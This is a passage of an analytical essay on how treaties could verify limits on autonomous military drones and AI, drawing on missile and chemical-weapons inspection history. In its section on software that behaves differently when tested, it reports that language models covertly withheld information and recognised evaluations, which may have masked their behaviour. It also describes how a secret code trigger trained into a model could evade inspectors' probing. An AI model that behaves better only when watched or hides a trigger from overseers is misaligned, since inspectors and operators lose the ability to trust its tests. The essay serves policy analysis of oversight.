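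Among the senior American negotiators, only Paul Nitze backed the broad reading, and he had supported the narrow one as recently as that May. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued for adopting the broad reading at once because some SDI projects needed a lot of advance planning. Reagan called the broad reading justified but kept the programme within the narrow one, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration restored the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

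Engineers could also plan tests that fell just outside the narrow reading. Zenith Star, a planned experiment, would have put into orbit a laser bright enough to destroy an ordinary missile hundreds of kilometres away. The Pentagon argued in 1988 that the test would comply, partly because the target rockets would accelerate downwards instead of upwards. A drone maker could similarly have its prototype break off ten metres above the dummy, or add an approval button that the operator presses without looking. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser the following year, suggested asking whether Washington would object if it saw the Soviet Union run the same test. The same question would be useful for drone trials, although two rivals might answer it differently.

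### Missile telemetry

A ban on certain tests is of little use unless outsiders can tell what happened in a test. With missiles, much of the evidence comes from telemetry, measurements such as speed and acceleration that the missile radios to the ground. Engineers rarely recover the missile intact, so they need these transmissions, which a rival can intercept.

SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons that never entered into force, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from encrypting or otherwise hiding missile-test telemetry whenever that impeded verification. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American who turned against the agreement describes a "Catch 22" in which the Soviet side promised not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to let the provisions cover what the Americans wanted to see.

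START, signed in 1991, had a simpler rule that required each country, with limited exceptions, to broadcast all the telemetry from a missile test unencrypted and hand over recordings of it. Within 65 days, the country also had to explain how to read most of the data, including the number of bits in a word, the number of frames a second and the position of each measurement. Its successor, New START, reduced the exchange to at most five flights a year. New START expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

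Drones can store their measurements on board instead of transmitting them by radio. Most return after a trial, and engineers can recover the memory card from the wreck of one that crashes. START restricted this kind of recording for missiles, where storing data in a recoverable capsule would have been an evasion, but it is the normal way to record a drone flight. An agreement on drone trials would therefore have to require the host to keep records and disclose them.

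### What a trial regime for drones might look like

The weapon rule as written allows trials, so negotiators would first have to add a trial rule. It could have two thresholds. A state would have to give notice of any field trial of a drone that recognises people, and it could not hold a trial in which such a drone attacks anything, even a dummy, without human approval. The regime could then work as follows:

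1. Two weeks before a trial, the host declares the place, the dates, the number of drones and operators, and whether it will use jamming.
2. On the day, observers pick some of the drones at random. The host copies the complete software from each, seals the copy and gives the observers its hash, which serves as a fingerprint.
3. The observers watch from an agreed distance, count the drones and control stations, and bring a radio receiver and a jammer of their own.
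4. Each drone records what its sensors picked up, when it chose a target, and who approved the attack and when. The host encrypts these logs and hands over their hashes before the observers leave.
5. The observers later choose a few attacks at random, and the host opens only those logs, in a secure room on its own territory.

Observing a rival's weapon tests is an old idea. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed between 1987 and 1990 that it and the Soviet Union watch each other's missile-defence tests, visit each other's laboratories and, in the last version of the proposal, give notice of tests.

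Simply timing the attacks would be informative. If 200 drones hit 200 dummies in ten minutes, and five operators approve the attacks, each operator has 15 seconds per attack. Negotiators would have to decide whether this counts as human approval, but they would have a measured number to discuss. Jamming would give a clearer result. If observers jam every link and the drones keep choosing and hitting dummies, nobody can have approved those attacks individually.

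Suppose 60 per cent of states developing a forbidden drone would stage such an attack in front of observers, and 3 per cent of other states would do so through a fault or a misunderstanding. Seeing the attack would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 69 per cent. But a state that knows observers are coming would probably hold that trial somewhere else. If only 6 per cent of the states developing the drone would let observers see it, the ratio is 2, and the suspicion rises only to 18 per cent.

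The duty to give notice of trials may matter more than the observers. An undeclared trial, like an undeclared programme, would be a breach in itself, so a rival with photographs of the trial would not have to prove that the weapon fired without a human command. The ABM Treaty's list of permitted test ranges had the same advantage.

### The X-62A

The United States has shown what a government might voluntarily disclose about a trial. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so a computer can fly it. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI pilots had flown it against a crewed F-16 the previous September, in what it called the first such dogfight in the air. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The two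 aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

Outsiders learned the place, the dates, the number of flights and the kind of task seven months after the dogfight. The Pentagon declined to say who had won, and outsiders learned nothing that would let them check DARPA's account. A satellite could have photographed two F-16s over a desert at the time, but the images would not have shown which one a computer was flying. Engineers originally designed the X-62A to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so even its flight path would have been poor evidence of what was flying it.

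The software changes would be the hardest detail for a verification regime to handle. A hundred thousand lines over 21 flights averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so a fingerprint of the software from the first flight would have been useless by the second. Observers would need a new fingerprint for every flight, and a match would prove only that the file was the same, not what the software does.

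The flights are weak evidence about the weapon rule, because the dogfights involved no live weapons and manoeuvring an aircraft is a different task from deciding to fire. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust such an AI to decide whether to launch weapons, the Associated Press reported. His remark is more relevant to the weapon rule than the flights are, but it is evidence of an attitude, which no inspector could have measured at the range.

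### Testing the trained model

Inspectors could also examine the trained model on its own. Thomas Reinhold, whose seven steps separate the model from the weapon that carries it, proposes two checks. In one, the host declares the data, code and settings used to train the model, and inspectors repeat the training and compare the result with the model on the drone. A close match supports the host's account of where the model came from.

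A single chip can repeat the training of a small drone model in days. Comparing the results is harder, because small rounding differences accumulate during training and an honest repetition may not produce an identical model. Inspectors would have to compare how the original and retrained models behave, and agree beforehand how much difference to accept. A host could hide a small amount of extra training within that margin. The host would also have to show inspectors its training footage, which might reveal what its sensors can see and where they have been. Even a perfect match would not show whether the model was meant for a rescue drone or a weapon.

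Reinhold's other check is to probe the model with constructed inputs. Inspectors might feed the drone's software a thermal image of a soldier in long grass, tell it that the radio link has failed, and see whether it orders an attack. As with the flights, 300 random scenarios without a forbidden attack would give them 95 per cent confidence that the software attacks in fewer than 1 per cent of such scenarios.

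Random probing is much less effective against a host that is hiding something. The host could make the drone wait for approval only until it receives a secret code, and act without approval after that. A 64-bit code has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so inspectors trying a million a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. They might find this trigger by reading the ordinary program around the model, but not if the host had trained the response into the model itself.

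Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with a nuclear case, in which a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and other experts could validate this method. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer trained models, but their methods do not yet produce results that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

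### Simulators, exercises and wars

The case for inspecting trials is weaker if armies can do most of their testing on computers. The AI that flew Kendall first learned in a simulator, and the engineers used real flights to check and improve what it had learned. If simulation replaced nine-tenths of the 299 flights in the earlier example, a rival's chance of noticing at least one would fall from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. Simulation would probably not replace every flight, because a simulator is only as good as its model of smoke, mud and enemy jamming. CNAS reports that the experts wanted test plans to state how far they rely on simulation and how it will be validated. We can only guess how many real flights a hurried army would insist on.

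The remaining flights do not have to look like trials. An army can fly a small drone inside a hangar, whereas a long-range missile crosses thousands of kilometres and is hard to miss. An army could also carry the camera and software on a crewed helicopter during an ordinary exercise and record which of its own soldiers the software would have attacked. The trial rule would not forbid this, because no weapon would attack anything. The army would still have to combine the software with the weapon at some point, but that might take only a few flights.

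An army at war can test a new drone on the enemy instead of on a range, without notice or observers, and learn more than it would from dummy targets. Inspecting trials is therefore most useful in peacetime, against states that are preparing for war.

### Software that behaves differently when tested

A weapon could also be programmed to keep within its limits only during tests. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Its software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, and reduced pollution only then. American regulators reported in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A drone could recognise a test more simply, by checking whether its coordinates lay inside a declared test range.

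Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but large language models, which the Pentagon wants for planning battles, sometimes detect that they are being tested without anyone having intended it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It used 26 kinds of test, none involving weapons, that gave a model some reason to withhold or distort information its users needed. After training intended to stop this covert behaviour, its rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

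But the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make a model more suspicious of a test, and more common when they made it less suspicious. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, and the rates in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

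Later results were similar. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. An inspector who tested a battle-planning model with invented scenarios would have the same difficulty.

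The small recognition models on drones almost certainly cannot tell when they are being tested, since they only label images. However, a developer could deliberately program the drone to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Inspectors can make that harder by jamming the satellite navigation signal or moving the trial without warning. They could test a language model by replaying the sealed logs of a real exercise, which lack the oddities of an invented scenario. That would make the test harder to recognise, but the host would have to hand over a detailed record of how its forces fight.

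## The case for inspecting weapons in service

A drone that passes its trials may be running different software by the time it reaches a brigade. Inspectors who visit the brigade can examine the machines the army would take to war, which are what its neighbours fear. Many research projects and prototypes never become weapons. Under the weapon rule, no one can find a breach before a weapon is in service, so inspectors do not have to argue about what a ministry meant by a phrase in a requirement.

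Limits on objects are clearer than limits on plans, and they leave civilian researchers alone. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed a series of agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and other industrial-age weapons. Lamberth and Scharre point out that none of these agreements tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Several failed because of how armies and navies used the weapons in war, but a submarine was easy to define. Similarly, a rule on drones in service would not affect a university group that trains software to find lost hikers.

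Inspectors would already have plenty of systems in service to examine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 uncrewed or AI-enabled military systems from public information and marks 14 as deployed. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target. It can reportedly choose targets by itself, and Russia has used it widely in Ukraine.

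### The missile factory at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with lookalike weapons under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) explains that both countries had to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The requirement covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range was above the limit. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a factory in Votkinsk and still assembled the SS-25 there.

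| | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | 2 | 3 |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 m | 3.07 m |
| Warheads | 3 | 1 |

Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, which slightly overstates the problem. The missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and weigh and measure railcars, but could not enter the factory. An X-ray machine would measure the second stage inside its canister, and the inspectors could have a canister opened eight times a year.

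Those openings did more to deter cheating than to prevent it. If 60 missiles left the factory in a year and six were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only one disguised missile, the chance would be 13 per cent. The X-ray machine was important because it could check every missile.

The inspectors also needed a method for missiles already in the field, since the Soviet Union was converting SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how they measured neutrons, which a nuclear warhead emits and a canister does not fully block. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings of both missiles at their bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the data. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. Even if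 every reading was normal, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Most other INF inspections needed only simple measurements of length, diameter and weight, according to FAS's *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, calls the neutron measurement the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with a weapon's nuclear components. The measurement worked because the host could not stop the weapon from emitting neutrons. Nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 overnight either, so the result was still valid days later.

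Software emits nothing comparable. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and two sets of weights can take up the same space and use the same power while producing different behaviour. This supports Fujimoto and Benz's conclusion that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. They are mainly concerned with large models that advise commanders. Their argument is somewhat weaker for the hypothetical drone, because its approval step may be a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can read.

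### Looking for AI inside a drone

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, asks how inspectors could establish whether a machine contains AI and which functions that AI could command. He argues that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, and that inspectors need to see only the few that matter to the rule. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, since a forbidden program could be hidden anywhere in it, but no army is likely to allow that.

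He divides the drone into two kinds of area. Inspectors may examine the hardware or code in a "verification zone". They may not look inside a "quarantine zone", so they assume that it contains AI. They then trace where the drone's weapon gets its order to fire. The drone passes if the order can come only from a person, through parts that inspectors have examined, and fails if it could come from a quarantine zone. A short program called a checkpoint can sit between the zones and filter instructions. For example, it might let through target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire.

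This approach would suit a drone that drops grenades. Inspectors would examine the release mechanism, the checkpoint and the radio receiver, while the army kept its cameras and recognition software secret. They would also have to examine the ground station, where a simple script could press the approval button in place of a person.

The jam-resistant drone is a harder case if it attacks by flying into people, because steering is then part of firing. Negotiators could put the detonator behind the checkpoint instead. But an operator could arm the detonator at launch, before the drone had found anyone, and inspectors would correctly trace the order to a human, so the rule would have to require human approval after the drone had chosen its target. Mittelsteadt also acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide into zones, so armies might have to introduce the design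 gradually as they replace old equipment.

Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of reading code. If the weapon-release system has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt considers this a blunt first check. A small drone can run its recognition software on an ordinary processor. Suppose 80 per cent of forbidden drones and 60 per cent of lawful ones carry an AI chip. Finding a chip would then multiply the odds of a violation by only about 1.3, and finding none would halve them.

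### Software updates after an inspection

Even a perfect inspection of the software may be out of date within an hour. Lamberth and Scharre expect intrusive inspections to remain a weak option until states can deal with fast updates across a whole fleet. They suggest two remedies: continuous monitoring and building the permitted behaviour into hardware.

To monitor the code, Mittelsteadt would have inspectors take a hash of the approved version and compare it with a hash taken on the next visit. An army could defeat this by restoring the approved version before the visit, so he also imagines a device on each drone that hashes the code at intervals and broadcasts the result. The device would have to read the drone's memory directly, because altered software could report the old hash. Inspectors could limit the check to code in the verification zone, which would let the army update everything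 else freely.

Mittelsteadt's other monitoring idea uses the faint electromagnetic emissions (Van Eck radiation) that computers give off while they run. A sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar, without reading the code. He cites DARPA-funded research in which a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But the emissions change as chips age, and radar jammers can disturb them. If the sensor raised a false alarm on one drone in a thousand each day, a fleet of 20,000 would produce 20 a day. The sensor would also miss a forbidden program that nobody had run yet, because the program would produce no emissions.

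Monitoring could also make a crisis worse. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update just before a conflict might trigger an alert and convince other states that the country making it was cheating. A device that broadcasts from a drone in the field also reveals the drone's location to the enemy.

Continuous monitoring at Votkinsk took a lot of work, even at a single gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans flew in ten cargo aircraft of furnishings and equipment in January 1989, and crews spent thousands of hours digging conduits, pouring concrete and laying cables. The inspectors worked 12-hour shifts. The X-ray machine was not in regular use until late March 1990, nearly 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

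By then the X-ray machine had caused a diplomatic dispute. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, but Soviet officials had not yet accepted that the machine was ready. The car waited in the American compound for eight days, until the officials announced that it would leave without an X-ray. The American commander had the missile's canister opened, as the treaty allowed, but two more missiles left that day without X-rays. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested formally, and experts from both countries spent five days at the site working out a compromise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This dispute arose even though both governments understood what the machine was for. Drones would be harder to inspect, because twenty thousand of them in dozens of depots would not all pass through one gate, and their software could be sent by radio.

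Hardware would be slower to change than software, which might be updated in minutes. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing the permitted code in read-only memory or building it into a special-purpose chip. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint would be a sensible part to fix in this way because it is small and the army could still update the rest of the drone. If replacing the circuit took half an hour per drone, a hundred technicians working ten hours a day would need ten days to convert 20,000 drones.

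This would leave the army with less flexibility. It could not quickly correct a fault in the fixed circuit. And if the circuit required a radio signal after the drone had chosen its target, the drone would lose the ability the army wanted when it wrote the requirement, which was to attack even when the enemy jammed its link.

### Limiting size, range or outward behaviour

Negotiators could avoid the software problem by limiting hardware instead. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance, payload and warhead. If states feared swarms of small drones hunting people, for instance, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. The INF Treaty took a similar approach. According to NTI's summary, it applied to all land-based missiles in the banned ranges, regardless of their equipment.

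Gubrud and Altmann (2013) likewise say in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify. Most such vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from crewed ones.

Under this approach, armies would lose the remotely piloted drones that obey the weapon rule along with the ones that break it. Few armies would accept that now, and the Pentagon has just asked for a huge increase in its drone budget. The approach also works less well for small drones than for large aircraft, because a soldier can turn a hobby drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade. Negotiators could address this by limiting the payload of all drones, but the rules would then also restrict civilian technology, including the drones farmers use to spray crops.

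Some physical features are not visible either. In 2018 Washington accused Moscow of fielding a missile whose range the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia replied that the range was shorter than alleged, so the treaty did not cover the missile, and that it had no intention of letting American inspectors look at it, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. The resident inspectors could not help because their monitoring had ended in May 2001, according to DTRA, an American defence agency. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

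Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating what a weapon visibly does. States could agree, for example, how close an armed autonomous ship may come to other ships and how it must signal before it uses force. Each navy could write its own software, as long as its ships followed the agreed rules. This would not work for systems whose behaviour outsiders cannot see, such as AI in nuclear command. A software update could also change a weapon's behaviour overnight.

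The weapon rule is difficult to enforce this way because an approved attack and an unapproved one look the same from the ground. Violations would be easier to see if the rule instead required any drone that loses its radio link to break off its attack. An opposing army with jammers would then test compliance every day, at no cost to the inspectors. But a drone that keeps attacking through jamming may still have a pilot, who controls it with a very good radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Suppose 90 per cent of autonomous drones and 30 per cent of piloted ones would get through a particular jammer. One successful attack would then be three times as likely if the drones were autonomous as if they were piloted. Five would be 243 times as likely if they were independent, but if a cable explains one of them, it probably explains all five.

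Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose criteria based on behaviour, though by this they mean the role AI plays inside the system. Their criteria cover a weapon if it cannot function without AI methods that carry particular risks, such as misidentifying targets, and the AI contributes to decisions about force, even under human oversight. They point out that a drone may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on its mission, so labelling the whole drone "autonomous" or "human-controlled" can mislead. Their criteria would cover such a drone in either mode, but they would also cover many drones that the weapon rule allows, and inspectors would still have to look inside the system to apply them.

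### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, who belong to a campaign group of scientists and other experts, consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They would instead have states prove afterwards that a person ordered each attack:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls and every command. Physical keys identify the operator and the responsible commander.
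2. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box" takes a hash of the record and stores it with the exact time. The name refers to the device's hardware and software, which would be public.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes. The state keeps the records themselves.
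5. If there is good evidence of an unapproved attack, the treaty organisation asks for the record and compares it with the hash.

The order at the station must come before the shot. Inspectors would learn nothing about an attack unless they had reason to investigate it.

The scheme works best for a vehicle that fires a missile and returns. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, and jamming could stop the box from sending or receiving anything beforehand. Inspectors would then have to compare totals. If observers had counted 2,000 drone strikes in a month and the control stations held only 400 approvals, the army would have to explain the other 1,600 strikes.

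A dishonest army could also fake approvals. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and software can now produce convincing video of hands on a control panel. Forgery would be harder, but not impossible, if the fake had to exist at the moment of the attack and match the drone's camera footage.

A more basic limitation is that these records show how an army has used a drone, while the weapon rule forbids having drones with the autonomous option in service at all. An army could keep the option on every drone and still produce perfect records until a major war began. Gubrud and Altmann recognise that states might secretly prepare such options, but reply that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. They argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that engagement records, routine inspections and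 national intelligence would together make cheating too risky for its "uncertain and hypothetical" military benefits. But an army that loses drones to jamming every day probably considers those benefits more certain.

A state accused of an unapproved attack could clear itself by producing a valid record, so refusing to produce one would count against it. But the record would also contain the drone's video, the operator's display and the time the operator took to decide. An army at war has good reasons to keep those from its enemy, even when the attack was lawful.

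## The case for using early signs to trigger inspections

Evidence of a military AI programme becomes stronger as the programme matures, but also harder to collect. An analyst can read a tender notice in an hour but will learn almost nothing from it about whether a state will break the weapon rule. Examining a drone's release mechanism might settle the question, but inspectors would have to get into a barracks to do it. Supporters of triggered inspections would therefore combine stages, using early signs to decide where to send inspectors, ideally while an army is still testing the weapon and before any brigade has it.

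Early evidence can be much weaker if it is used only to trigger an inspection. A bulk purchase of thermal cameras can't justify sanctions, but it can justify a visit, during which inspectors could find the proof that sanctions require.

Nuclear safeguards already work partly in this way. Baker found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that followed also sends inspectors to suspect sites, and Baker knew of no major failure in it when he wrote in 2023. (A failure that nobody has discovered would not be on his list.)

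Several weak signs together can also justify an inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a fictional case that experts worked through at a workshop. An anonymous factory worker tells an American paediatrician abroad that his plant makes "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted phone call, two managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night. If each sign were independent and three times as likely at a plant making chemical weapons as at one that was not, the three together would raise the probability that the plant makes them from 2 per cent to about 36 per cent. That is too low to establish guilt, but in the exercise the United States requests an inspection.

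### Two hundred sites and one violator

Suppose 200 industrial sites in one country use enough electricity to hide the 30,000 chips of a forbidden training run, and one of them does. Inspectors have a remote indicator, such as infrared images that show more waste heat than a site's declared business should produce. It flags 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. The expected number of flagged sites is

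0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 199 ≈ 11

If inspectors visit all 11, and a visit to a guilty site finds the violation 90 per cent of the time, the chance of catching the violator is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

Eleven visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 5 per cent chance of finding the violator, and inspectors would have to visit 160 random sites to raise that chance to 72 per cent. The indicator achieves 72 per cent with 11 visits, even though it is poor evidence against any particular site. A flag raises the probability that a site is the violator from 0.5 to about 7 per cent, so at least ten of the 11 visits will be to innocent sites.

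The result depends on the violator not reacting. As in the inspection game, a violator that knows the inspectors' plan will work around it, perhaps by releasing the heat into a river. If the guilty site then looks like all the others, the indicator flags it only 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than choosing sites at random.

Inspectors are even less likely to find a violation if one trick defeats both checks. Suppose the host forges the site's electricity records, which both the indicator and the inspectors depend on. The indicator again flags the site 5 per cent of the time, but a visit now finds the violation only 10 per cent of the time.

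| Case | Sites visited | Chance of catching the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and inspections work as intended | 11 | 72% |
| Random choice, no indicator | 11 | 5% |
| Violator hides the heat | 10 | 4.5% |
| Forged records fool both checks | 10 | 0.5% |
| Inspectors visit every site, honest records | 200 | 90% |
| Inspectors visit every site, forged records | 200 | 10% |

Inspectors can partly make up for a hidden sign by adding random visits. Those visits fail when the records are forged, so the only remedy then is a different kind of inspection.

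A second indicator has a similar problem. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, and inspectors visit any site that either one flags, detection rises from 72 to 86 per cent, with about 20 visits. If it misses every violator that the first one misses, detection stays at 72 per cent and it may only add false alarms.

The best early signs are those that a violator cannot remove without hurting its own programme. The size of a computing cluster is a better sign than published tenders, because a state that shrinks its cluster to escape notice adds years to its training time, while an army can stop publishing tenders and lose very little.

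### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most ambitious system for turning a suspicion into a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and an annex, any party can ask for a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then carries it out:

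1. The accuser names the country, the site and the point of entry, and supplies the information behind its suspicion.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. If it disputes the boundary of the site, it proposes another within 24 hours of their arrival. After 72 hours at that boundary without agreement, the host's version becomes final. Meanwhile the host has to record every vehicle that leaves the site.
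5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours. The host may cover or remove sensitive items that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
6. The council reviews the report, and considers both whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right.

The timetable suits chemicals, which can leave residues and have to be removed by truck, but it would suit software badly. In far less than 12 hours, a host could stop a training run or send drones an update that restores the approval step, and neither would appear in a record of vehicles. The host would find it harder to remove 30,000 chips.

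No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation trains for one every year, but it might still struggle to get inspectors in quickly because 51 parties had not designated a point of entry for them.

The United States has publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting inspections. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, gives several reasons why governments hold back. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources. Inspectors may find nothing conclusive, especially if nobody knows exactly where to look. The council may block the request, and the accused can retaliate by demanding to see a sensitive site in the accuser's country. Governments also see a request as a confrontation and often prefer to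 raise the matter privately. Tucker adds that the longer the procedure goes unused, the harder it becomes for anyone to use it first.

In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Syria had postponed the first visit by four weeks and the inspectors had not seen every area. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection, preferably with several allies so that no single country invited retaliation. The United States had enough intelligence to target the site, so it could presumably have marked the boundary of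 the area to be inspected. But Greengarden also thinks Syria might have refused to let the inspectors in.

The system fails before the council votes, when a government has to decide whether to accuse another in public. The vote itself probably did not stop Washington, because eleven friendly council members are enough to keep a request from being blocked, and Greengarden counts twelve likely ones. The OPCW's staff cannot act in a government's place, because the convention does not let them start any investigation, as the director-general reminded the council in October 2025 (OPCW (2025)).

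An AI treaty could easily copy this weakness or make it worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and others, 2025), a draft treaty, allows challenge inspections based on credible information, but only if its Executive Council approves them by consensus. A single objecting member could therefore protect a violator. Under the chemical treaty, 31 council members must object to stop a challenge inspection, and even so, no state has ever requested one.

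The nuclear record is more encouraging. Baker reports that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access, because visits there are politically much easier to request. American inspectors at Votkinsk were likewise allowed eight canister openings a year without having to accuse anyone.

### What past treaties suggest about inspectors

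*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published in June 2026, proposes triggering inspections without an accuser. It draws on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015, taken from Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and leaves aside whether an AI treaty is politically possible.

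| Question | Treaties between two states | Treaties among many states |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | The parties inspect each other in 95% of cases | An international body inspects in 47% of cases |
| Clauses against interfering with national technical means | All 10 | None |
| Clauses against concealment | All 7 | None |

They also found that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

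The tenfold difference between the two kinds of treaty rests on a handful of examples, because international bodies inspect in only 4.9 per cent of the two-state cases, which in a set of 99 can be at most four mechanisms. The finding on national technical means also does not appear to account for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had many parties and prohibited both interference and concealment. An AI treaty with such clauses would therefore be less novel than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. The broad pattern is still plausible, because two states can manage mutual inspections far more easily than a hundred can.

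Their proposal for a multilateral AI treaty has three layers:

- A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a state.
- An unexplained jump in computing would automatically set off a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

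The third layer is meant to address the chemical treaty's problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, but nobody has requested one against a state without a patron either.

Like chip inspections, the network would do little to help inspectors verify compliance with the weapon rule. They would need other signs to trigger inspections under that rule, such as an undeclared trial or a delivery of drones with too few control stations for operators to approve their attacks.

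### What could go wrong with an automatic trigger

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work, but a great deal depends on it. If inspectors wrongly report a violation at one innocent site in a hundred, visiting ten innocent sites, as in the example above, carries about a 10 per cent chance of a false finding in each round. The chance of a true finding is 72 per cent when there is a violator, but most years may have none. If there is a violator only every tenth year, and inspectors do one round a year, about 58 per cent of their findings will be false. A treaty body would therefore need a second, different check before announcing a violation.

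If inspectors took new images every month and each month's errors were independent of the last, they would make about 120 visits a year. Scher's draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so inspectors would reach the cap in two months. In practice, many errors would repeat. A steelworks that looks too hot in January will look too hot in February, and inspectors can record the reason after one visit.

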